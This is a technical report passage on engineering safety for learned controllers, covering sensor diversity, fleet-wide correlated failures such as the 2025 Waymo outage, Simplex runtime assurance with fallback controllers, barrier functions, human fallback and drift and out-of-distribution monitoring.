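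Even 13% is far higher than the 0.4% rate at which random changes of the same size defeated the second controller in that pair. The comparison is rough, because each controller moves the robot along its own path and may handle states from another's path badly for that reason alone. Some of the states may also defeat any controller, for example because the robot is already toppling. Adversarial states are rare in normal operation, so these figures do not measure how often controllers would fail together in service.

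Other experiments found differences between controllers. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), opponents that had learned to defeat one simulated robot harmed others to varying degrees. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes six controllers that learned to handle a bowl from the same data. One missed the bowl nine times, and three never missed it.

Engineers can also create such differences deliberately. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (2022) proposes training a series of driving controllers, each of which must perform well and take a measurably different path from the earlier ones, so that at least one may still work if the road changes. *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2023) trained controllers on separate regions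 of a simulated task and switched to whichever had the most experience of the current region. Together, the controllers reached the goal from every starting position. Both methods use one controller at a time, which avoids averaging incompatible plans but requires a reliable way to choose between controllers.

Voting also gives some protection against attacks. Under a strong attack by Gao and colleagues, the three traffic-sign networks were right 47% to 57% of the time. Their weighted vote was right 62% of the time, which is still far too inaccurate for a car.

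### A camera and a lidar in fog

Engineers can avoid many shared causes of error through functional diversity, which means giving the second channel a different method as well as a different sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car whose learned perception system has a separate obstacle check based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The check groups nearby laser reflections into objects by their geometry and needs no training. An unfamiliar type of vehicle might confuse two camera networks trained on similar pictures, but the lidar check responds to the vehicle's shape and position without having to recognise it.

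The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. It will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y is at least

y = kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the check would be certain to detect anything at least 0.7 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres.

The guarantee holds only under the conditions its proof assumes, and those conditions may not hold in fog. Water droplets scatter laser light much as they scatter visible light, so distant objects return weaker laser reflections, the fog can return false ones, and cameras lose contrast.

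Suppose 1% of driving happens in fog. A camera network and a lidar check each miss one obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog. A second camera network misses half of the obstacles the first one misses, while the lidar's misses are independent of the camera's within each type of weather. A radar misses one obstacle in 100 in any weather, because its longer waves pass through fog easily but show less detail.

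| Pair | Both miss in clear weather | Both miss in fog | Both miss overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two camera networks | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Camera and radar | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

A camera paired with lidar has a tenth as many joint misses as two camera networks, but 99% of the camera-lidar misses happen in fog. Radar is the worst of the three sensors in clear weather but the best partner for the camera, because it works well in the conditions where the camera performs badly. Assuming that sensors fail independently within fog makes both mixed pairs (camera-lidar and camera-radar) look better than they are, since fog varies in thickness and the thickest fog would probably cause most of the misses.

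Functional diversity also helps only with functions that both channels perform. The lidar check can detect an object in the road but cannot read a traffic light. It would not have kept Waymo's cars waiting behind a school bus when the lane beside the bus was clear.

Bansal and colleagues let the safety check use lane markings detected by a learned component, so that it does not brake for objects outside the car's path. They allow this because lane detection and the learned obstacle detection do not use each other's output, so a mistake in one cannot spread to the other. But both can use the same camera, and a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once. Designers therefore have to look for shared inputs as well as connections between programs.

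### One model in every car

Correlation between channels makes each car less safe, whereas correlation between cars can leave the average risk unchanged but make failures happen all at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars each stall on one day in 1,000. An average of one car stalls per day, whether or not the stalls are correlated. If the stalls are independent, six or more cars stall on the same day only about once in 1,700 days. If they share a single cause, the whole fleet stalls on one day in 1,000 and no cars stall on the other days.

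On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo explained the failure three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the failure. However, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over. The account gives no figures for requests, waiting times or stalled cars.

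A rough calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can stop a fleet. Suppose 500 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Five remote workers can answer 300 requests an hour, six times the usual 50. If traffic signals then go dark and each moving car requests help twice an hour, the workers can keep only 150 cars moving, since those cars send 300 requests an hour. The other 350 are waiting at any given time, for about 70 minutes each.

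Each car in this example behaves cautiously and reasonably, and tests on one car at a time would find nothing wrong. The staffing is adequate as long as the cars need help at different times. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society makes a similar point about treating each car as independent. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first.

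The power cut may also have weakened the backup just as the cars needed it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how much the lost connections contributed. The Axios article also warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block streets during an earthquake, flood or fire.

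Waymo said the confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also relies more often on the car's own decisions. Having more remote workers on call would keep the human check but cost more.

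One update can correct every car that shares a model, but a bad one can also affect them all, as with the school buses. A company could limit the damage by running two different models, each in half the fleet. No single car would be safer, and the company would have to test both models, but a mistake in one would leave the other half of the fleet running. This would not have helped much in San Francisco if both halves had sent their questions to the same remote workers.

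## Safe envelopes and fallback controllers

A second controller can make a system safer without being as capable as the first. The tank's high-level trip cannot hold a steady level. It can only close the inlet valve, but that prevents an overflow if it happens early enough. Lui Sha turned this idea into a general method, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The wider family of such methods is called runtime assurance. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that Simplex was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on critical equipment. A learned controller poses much the same problem, because nobody can fully verify it beforehand.

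### One control cycle

A Simplex system has a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified fallback controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor uses a safe envelope, the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. This envelope is smaller than the set of states that are currently harmless. For example, a tank that is 99% full, with its inlet valve wide open and nothing draining, has not overflowed, but it is outside the envelope if the fallback cannot close the valve in time.

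Each cycle, the learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command. The monitor predicts the state the command would produce by the next cycle. If that state is inside the envelope, the command goes to the actuator; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while the plant is still inside. The learned controller regains control only when the plant is well inside the envelope, because switching back at the edge could make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

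Nesti and colleagues tested a safe envelope with a fallback controller on a pendulum that balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network did the balancing, with a classical controller as the fallback. They calculated an ellipsoid of angles and speeds from which the fallback can restore balance, and an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. A monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control and the fallback restored balance.

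The pendulum experiments omitted the prediction step because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was conservative. No tests failed as a result. In principle, though, one bad command could move the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks.

### An argument that ignores the learned part

A short inductive proof shows that Simplex keeps the plant safe if it starts inside the envelope. The monitor forwards a learned command only if the next state is also inside. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by the definition of the envelope it can prevent harm from there. Either way, the plant is safe after this cycle and the fallback can still keep it safe, so the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

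This proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so it holds whether the controller is excellent, random or under an attacker's control. It doesn't require a list of the controller's possible errors, or any assumption about whether another network would make the same ones.

The proof still requires that engineers drew the envelope correctly, the monitor measures the true state, the switch happens early enough, and a safe fallback exists and works. Bansal and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their car with a lidar check, under the stated assumptions that every sensor works, the brakes work, and every obstacle stands still. The guarantee also covers obstacles that move away from the car, which makes it useful on a motorway, but it does not cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

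### How early the tank must switch

Let the tank be 3.5 m deep. With the inlet valve fully open and no outflow, the level rises 0.025 m every second. After the trip's level switch operates, 8 seconds pass before the valve starts to move, and the valve then closes steadily over 12 seconds. The level rises

0.025 × 8 = 0.20 m

during the delay. While the valve closes, the flow falls steadily from full to nothing, so it averages half:

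0.025 × 12 / 2 = 0.15 m

The trip must therefore act at least 0.35 m below the brim, at a level of 3.15 m or lower. The tank's trip is set at exactly 3.15 m, which is 90% of the depth. At this setting the water would stop right at the brim, so a small error in any assumption could cause an overflow.

| What is wrong | True level at the switch | Further rise | Excess over the brim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
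| Nothing | 3.15 m | 0.35 m | 0 |
| A new pump raises the level at 0.03 m/s | 3.15 m | 0.42 m | 0.07 m |
| The level switch reads 0.1 m low | 3.25 m | 0.35 m | 0.10 m |
| The delay has grown to 12 s | 3.15 m | 0.45 m | 0.10 m |
| The valve sticks open | 3.15 m | No limit | No limit |

The usual remedy is a larger margin. To allow for both a sensor that reads 0.1 m low and 4 extra seconds of delay, the engineers would set the trip 0.55 m below the brim, at 84% of the depth. But they can only allow for errors whose size they have considered, and a stuck valve requires a second valve because no margin helps against it.

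A monitor that knows the valve's position can sometimes use a smaller margin, but only if the trip cuts the learned controller off from the valve as soon as the level switch operates. If the valve is open by a fraction v and stays there during the 8-second delay, the level rises 0.2v m before the valve starts to close and 0.15v² m while it closes. A half-open valve then needs a margin of only 0.14 m. If the learned controller can keep opening the valve during the delay, and the valve opens as fast as it closes, the worst case from half open is 0.31 m, close to the 0.35 m needed for a fully open valve.

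In the pendulum experiment, the slowest of 10,000 exchanges with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so the monitor also switched to the fallback if the network missed its deadline. Su, Robinson and colleagues also treat a late command as a fault in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2026), and their system switches when the delay passes a chosen limit. A short limit reduces performance because it triggers the fallback often, while a long one leaves the plant running on old information.

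The fallback controller must also survive whatever disables the learned one. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Only the fallback's virtual machine could reach the motor. A crash or break-in on the neural network's side could therefore stop the network's commands from arriving, but could not stop the fallback.

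### Reachable sets, barrier functions and shields

The tank's monitor needs only one threshold because the worst case is obvious. Engineers have several more general ways to check whether a command keeps the plant inside its envelope.

Reachability analysis calculates every state the plant could soon reach, allowing for measurement error, disturbances and any commands the learned controller might give. The monitor switches to the fallback controller if any of those states lies outside the envelope. Suppose the tank's monitor checks the level every 2 seconds and the sensor is accurate to 0.02 m. A reading of 3.08 m could mean a true level of 3.10 m, and the level could rise another 0.05 m to 3.15 m before the next check. So the monitor has to switch at that reading.

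For a plant with several changing quantities, the set of reachable states quickly becomes a complicated shape, which a program has to enclose in a simpler one. The enclosure includes states the plant cannot reach, and this excess grows with each step. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If that box turns by another 45 degrees, the next box is twice as wide as the original square. The monitor then switches to the fallback controller too early, because the enclosure contains unsafe states that the plant cannot reach. More exact shapes reduce the problem but take longer to compute, which is a drawback when the monitor must respond within milliseconds.

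A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach the edge of its envelope. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu give the definition in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025). Let the state x change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the change that happens without a command and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. A smooth function B is a barrier function if B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state, B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state, and

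∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

wherever B(x) ≥ 0. The first term is the rate at which B changes. The function α increases with B and is zero when B is zero. Far from the edge, the inequality lets B fall quickly. At the edge it does not let B fall at all, so the plant cannot cross.

For the tank, let B be the distance from the water to the brim, 3.5 − h, and let α(B) be 0.05B. If nothing drains, the level rises at 0.025u, where u is the fraction by which the valve is open, and the inequality becomes

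−0.025u + 0.05B ≥ 0, or u ≤ 2B.

At 0.35 m below the brim, the valve may be at most 70% open. At 0.1 m, it may be at most 20% open, and at the brim it must be shut. A safety filter enforces these limits with the smallest possible change to the learned controller's command. If the controller commands 60% at 0.1 m, the filter reduces the command to 20%, and if it commands 10%, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

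This calculation assumes a valve that moves instantly. With α(B) = 0.25B, the rule would allow a fully open valve until the water was 0.1 m from the brim. A valve that takes 12 seconds to close would then let in another 0.15 m. The designers can put the valve opening v into the function as well:

B = 3.5 − h − 0.15v²

The last term is the rise that an open valve causes while it closes, so B reaches zero just when the valve has to start closing at full speed. To handle the 8-second delay, the filter would also have to apply the inequality to the state it predicts for 8 seconds ahead.

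Such functions are hard to find for complicated plants with limited actuators. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) adds that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. If two limits conflict, there may be no permitted command.

Some researchers train a neural network to serve as B. The network must then be checked, because it is a learned component in the part of the system meant to make learning safe. Checking a six-dimensional state space at 100 points per dimension would take 10¹² points, while a single path through that space needs only about 100. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check B while the system runs, and only over the states it could reach soon. If their monitor observes the plant every 0.1 seconds and the plant needs 2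 seconds to stop, each check has to cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. They tried the method on a satellite rendezvous task. It avoids checking regions the satellite never visits, but it discovers a bad B only during the mission.

In reinforcement learning, a filter on the controller's choices is called a shield. When the controller picks from a short list of actions, the shield removes any that would take the plant outside the envelope. Engineers can use a shield during training to prevent trial and error from causing damage. They probably have to keep it afterwards, because a controller that has never been allowed to overflow the tank has had little chance to learn to avoid it.

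A shield can also offer only actions that are in the controller's action set. The controller that Takami and colleagues trained could close its valve by at most 3 percentage points every 2 seconds. On the tank, closing a fully open valve at that rate would take 67 seconds and let in about 0.83 m of water, even with no delay. The shield would therefore have to start restricting the controller at 76% of the depth, while a trip with direct access to the valve could act at a much higher water level.

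### A proof meets a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested how well a proven envelope works on a delivery robot, whose real motion may differ from the equations used in the proof. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The fallback was a simple path-following rule. The researchers calculated in advance the positions and headings from which it could bring the robot back without crossing the 1 m limit. This calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. On the robot, the monitor only had to look up the result, which took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

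They then reversed the main controller's steering to imitate a fault. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The monitor looked ahead by one control step, or 0.05 seconds, just as the proof requires. On the real robot, that was nowhere near enough:

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation with one fallback | Largest deviation with two fallbacks |
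| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof was correct for a robot that changes speed and direction instantly. A real robot's wheels slip and its motors take time to respond, so by the time the monitor switched to the fallback controller, the robot had already left the region from which that controller could recover. Looking further ahead compensates for this by making the monitor switch sooner. But the researchers found the safe look-ahead by trying several, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from a fairly small number of tests instead of the proof. They suggest adding slip and motor delay to the equations so that the proof covers both effects.

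After these trials, a neural network drove the robot around an urban test track. The network had learned from recordings of people driving the robot. In three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the fallback stepped in about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. This is encouraging, but the network was mostly driving well, so these runs were a much easier test of the fallback than the injected faults.

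### Pulling up before the ground

Runtime assurance has saved lives on fighter aircraft, where the pilot takes the role of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

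Weber reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. This can happen when pilots lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too long on a target. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes one such case, which was Auto GCAS's fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now lists 12 saves, in which 13 pilots and 12 aircraft were saved.

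The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which would prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory helped develop the system and Lockheed Martin makes it, so both have an interest in a good record. A count of saves also leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. Even 12 successes and no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22% per emergency.

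Still, the saves are real, and the design shows what makes Simplex work. The ground does not move, and the Air Force has maps of it. The air above the aircraft is almost always free, so a simple fallback exists. The system also waits until the last moment. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, requires it to activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. If it interfered with ordinary low flying, pilots would soon get annoyed and switch it off.

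The same developers have built a version that avoids other aircraft. Its envelope is harder to define because the other aircraft can also turn, and two aircraft that dodge in the same direction may still collide.

Garmin's Autoland, a much more complicated fallback for small aircraft, takes over the whole flight, chooses an airport and lands. AvioRadar's *Garmin Autoland saves an aircraft for the first time* describes its first use in a real emergency, on a Beechcraft King Air over Colorado in December 2025. Reports differ on whether the pilot was incapacitated. An automatic landing is far harder to verify than a pull-up, but it can be worth having when nobody aboard is able to fly the aircraft.

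### When stopping is dangerous

Critics of Simplex object that many tasks have no simple fallback. A tank can close its valve and a reactor can insert its control rods, but a car in traffic cannot always stop safely. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m and 5 seconds to stop. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard travels 45 m farther before stopping. The stop is therefore safe only if every follower keeps at least a 45 m gap, which the car cannot enforce. The stopped car also becomes an obstacle, as when Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco and blocked streets even though each had stopped cautiously.

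Designers can provide several fallbacks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests restricting a single bad action when that is enough and handing over control completely when the problem is worse. Depending on the machine, the fallback might be emergency braking, driving at low speed or, for a drone, hovering. A car could slow down, pull onto the hard shoulder if there is one, and stop in its lane only as a last resort.

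Each addition makes the fallback harder to verify. To pull over, the car must find the shoulder, check that it is free and change lanes, which takes perception nearly as good as normal driving requires. If the fallback uses learned perception for this, the proof again depends on a learned component. A company can avoid part of the difficulty by keeping the car on roads where a simple fallback works, such as low-speed streets with space to stop, but this shrinks the operating domain.

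### What a cautious envelope costs

A fallback that takes over too readily can make the learned controller useless. Bansal and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator with a learned driver that failed to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs, while a safety layer always stopped the car in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the unprotected car finished every route, but a car with an older safety layer that brakes for anything nearby finished only one in ten.

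The researchers' own version, which relies on the learned driver's lane detection, only eases off the throttle for obstacles beside the car's lane. With this version, the car finished seven in ten routes without a collision. In a separate test with another driving program, the safety layer passed the positions of missed obstacles to the planner. The planner often changed lanes early enough to keep going, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

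Jäger and colleagues used a different method to give the main controller more room to deviate. Their monitor accounts for only the bends the robot is about to meet, not every bend it might ever meet. They also used two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from larger deviations and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, using both fallbacks let the main controller stray 0.44 m on average before the monitor stepped in, compared with 0.41 m with the slow fallback alone.

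Each of these gains adds a premise to the proof. The seven finished routes depend on correct lane detection, the robot's extra room depends on a correct estimate of the bend, and the tank's smaller margin depends on a correct reading of the valve. Adding a premise can be reasonable, since people will soon switch off a safety layer that lets the vehicle finish only one route in ten. But designers who relax the envelope should record the new premise and check it like the others.

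### What the monitor cannot see

A monitor with bad information can apply a perfect rule and still let the plant leave its envelope. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a car whose internal picture of the scene is missing a pedestrian. Everything the car then computes may follow logically from that incomplete picture.

The most direct protection is to give the monitor its own sensors. Nesti and colleagues built a rover that steered down a corridor with a neural network, but its monitor used only lidar and processed the data without a learned model. The monitor lowered the speed limit in steps as the rover approached an obstacle, then stopped the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 0.1 seconds. Designers can also widen the envelope's margin by the largest error they expect from the sensor, or switch to the fallback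 when two sensors disagree. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs or low confidence can also trigger the switch.

The rover also shows how easily a safety design can come to rely on the learned component. The corridor was only about 2 m wide, and generous safety zones at the sides would have stopped the rover constantly. The researchers shrank these zones, partly because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, so part of the reason for the smaller zones no longer applied. The rover still got through without a collision because the monitor limited its speed near the walls.

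An accurate monitor can also miss faults that its envelope doesn't cover. Tsai and Hariri, in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), gave a simulated car faulty instructions that would make it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Adding checkpoints, forbidden areas and fuel to the envelope raised this to 73%. The car still entered a forbidden area in 15% of runs, so adding a rule to the envelope did not guarantee that the car could always follow it.

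The collision monitor worked as designed, but it could protect only what someone had specified. The reward that left out overflow had the same limitation. Simplex removes the need to predict how a learned controller will fail, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harm.

### Handing over to a person

Many systems use a person as the fallback. People can deal with situations that no designer foresaw, and they can decide that the specification itself is wrong. But they need time to notice a problem, work out what is happening and act.

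The tank's "High" alarm sounds at 70%, or 2.45 m. In the worst case, the level reaches the trip point 28 seconds later. If an operator were the only protection and took two minutes to understand the alarm, the water would rise 3 m before the operator acted and another 0.35 m while the valve closed. The alarm would have to sound 3.35 m below the brim, when the tank was nearly empty. A wide-open valve therefore needs an automatic trip, although an operator can handle a slow loss of calibration.

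Human operators also get little practice as the fallback. The learned controller fails dangerously 0.3 times a year, or about once every three years. If five crews share the shifts, each crew will face such a failure about once every 17 years. Improving the controller reduces this practice further. The operators' task is also harder than before, since Adelard expects operators of AI systems to diagnose the AI's faults as well as the plant's.

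People also tend to trust automation too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Stein reviews the evidence in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) and distinguishes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. In one set of flight simulator studies, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false alert after saying they would not.

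In 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq trusted the system's classification of two friendly aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows a related problem, in which automation hands control to people who are not ready for it in an emergency. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, responded inappropriately. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. Stein cautions against blaming the accident on automation bias alone.

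Medical studies provide better numbers, though doctors reading an AI's advice are in a different situation from operators taking over a plant. In one randomised trial, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations of the biased advice barely helped. Across several studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting the AI.

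Experts make fewer of these errors than novices, but they still make them. According to Stein, training works better when it exposes people to deliberate failures than when it only warns them that failures can happen. Adding a second person may not help much, because teams in one experiment did no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. A person can also give a cautious system permission to do something dangerous, as the remote assistant did by wrongly answering "No" to the Waymo car's prompt about the school bus.

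A person is more useful after the automatic fallback has made the plant safe. On the rover, an operator had to acknowledge each safety stop before the network could drive again. The tank's operators could do the same after a trip, when the valve is closed and they have plenty of time to find out why the level rose. This safeguard can weaken over time. Stein warns that people gradually stop checking a system they expect to be reliable. An operator who has restarted the controller fifty times without trouble may not look at the records before the next restart.

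## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and gradual drift in service

A fallback controller protects the tank at the last moment. Engineers would rather find a fault weeks earlier, while the level is normal and they have time for repairs. Nuclear plants already monitor their sensors for loss of calibration, and developers of learned controllers are trying to build similar checks for inputs that the training data did not cover.

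### Comparing sensors with one another

Technicians traditionally calibrate a reactor's pressure, level and flow sensors during refuelling shutdowns. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, estimates that more than 90% of these sensors stay within their limits for a whole fuel cycle. Calibration can also do harm, for example when a pressure surge damages a healthy sensor. Plants would therefore like to calibrate only the sensors that need it.

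*Online monitoring technology to extend calibration intervals of nuclear plant pressure transmitters* (Hashemian, 2021) describes how to find sensors that have drifted. A computer averages the readings of all the sensors that measure the same quantity and flags any sensor that deviates from the average by more than a set limit. The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports a trial at Sizewell B in England, where technicians also calibrated the sensors by hand. The two methods agreed on 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, the computer flagged a sensor that turned out to be fine, and in 0.5% it missed a bad one. If about a tenth of the sensors needed adjustment, as at other plants, the computer missed roughly one bad sensor in 20. AMS, the company that developed the method, says that six US reactor units have permission to use it.

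Suppose the tank has three level sensors and some of them read low by d points. The deviations from the average are then:

| Sensors reading low | Deviation of each low sensor | Deviation of each healthy sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2d/3 | d/3 |
| Two | d/3 | 2d/3 |
| Three | 0 | No healthy sensor left |

With a limit of three points, the computer flags a single drifting sensor once its error passes 4.5 points. If two sensors drift together, it flags the healthy one. If all three drift together, the average drifts with them, so the computer flags none, just as a voter would reject none.

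The NRC staff raised this problem during their review. Plant records contained no sign of shared drift, but the approved method still requires technicians to calibrate at least one sensor in each group at a fixed maximum interval, as a "backstop". At the tank, the yearly dipstick check of one sensor would be this backstop. Once that sensor was reset, its readings would differ from those of the other two, so the comparison would work again.

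The comparison also covers only the plant's operating range. Three sensors that agree at 50% all year may still be wrong at 90%, where the trip must act. The NRC staff expect a plant to keep calibrating a sensor on a schedule if the plant cannot justify relying on the comparison for the unused part of the range.

### Checking the level against physics

A physical model can reveal an error that all the level sensors share. If the tank drains by gravity through an outlet valve whose position the plant records, the outflow at a given valve position is proportional to the square root of the depth. If the sensors read 50% but the tank is 60% full, the outflow will be √(60/50) ≈ 1.095 times the expected value. A flow meter accurate to 2% could reveal a level error of about two percentage points.

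Engineers have to choose the physical relation carefully. They could also predict the level by adding up inflow minus outflow, which works well over a few minutes. But if the measured difference is off by only 0.1% of the full inlet flow, the prediction drifts by 2.2 m a day, more than half the depth of the tank. The square-root relation does not accumulate error this way, although sludge in the outlet would reduce the flow and could hide a sensor that reads low.

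### Adding up small discrepancies

A drifting sensor produces many small discrepancies before it produces a large one. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the latest discrepancy, m is its normal average, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The sum S_t starts at zero and cannot go below it, so months with low discrepancies do not offset later months with high ones. The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a chosen level h.

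For the tank, let x_t be the monthly average of the level estimated from the outflow minus the level the sensor reports. With a healthy sensor, it averages zero and has a standard deviation of one point. Set k to 0.5. If the sensor starts to read low by an extra half point each month, x_t averages 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and without random scatter S_t would be 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5. The choice of h then sets both the delay and the rate of false alarms:

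| Alarm level h | Average time between false alarms | Month of alarm | Sensor error by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 | 2 points |
| 4 | 28 years | 5 | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 1,600 years | 7 | 3.5 points |

These false-alarm figures assume that the scatter follows a bell curve and is independent from month to month. At h = 4, a plant with 100 such tests would get three to four false alarms a year, so its operators might accept the extra two months' delay at h = 8.

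The test is most useful for small, lasting errors. Suppose the sensor reads one point low and stays there. An alarm on single readings, set to give a false alarm every 28 years, would take 25 months on average to detect the error. The cumulative sum with h = 4 would take about eight months.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller may fail on an unusual combination of readings even when every sensor is accurate. Adelard uses the term environment monitor for a component that checks whether the inputs are within the range the controller can handle. The monitor can check inputs against fixed limits and measure how far they are from the training data.

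A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes account of how the readings normally vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The vector x holds the current readings, μ holds their averages in the training data, and the matrix Σ holds their variances and covariances. Suppose level and outflow have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is only 2.1, because high levels and high outflows usually occur together. If the level is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the outflow 1.5 below, D is 6.7, though each reading looks ordinary on its own.

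Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, because moving a camera slightly can change almost every pixel. Developers therefore often measure distance in feature space, using the signals inside a trained network. The monitor then depends on which features the network has learned to detect. Two scenes that differ in an important way may produce almost the same internal signals, so the measured distance between them will be small.

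### Disagreement within an ensemble

Adelard's other relevant category is the health monitor, which checks for signs of uncertainty in the model. One such sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points. Because all the models have learned to fit the training data, they should agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. However, separately trained models often make the same mistakes, which weakens this method.

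Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this kind of alarm on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted how each push would change the scene. Under normal conditions, their disagreement indicated the size of the error one step ahead fairly well. The researchers then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. The alarm flagged 2% of these runs, fewer than the 5% it was set to flag when nothing was wrong.

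A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement among the three networks more than any change in friction did. None of the networks had learned to use the block's response to earlier pushes, which was the evidence that the floor was slippery. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would not help if its members also failed to use this evidence. The gap between the predicted and actual next image, by contrast, roughly doubled on the slippery floor. It can be measured only after the robot has moved, which is too late for choosing the current push but early enough to stop the next one.

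### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set the threshold for a monitor's score with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. For example, an engineer could record the highest score in each of 99 normal runs of the tank and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next run is also normal, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

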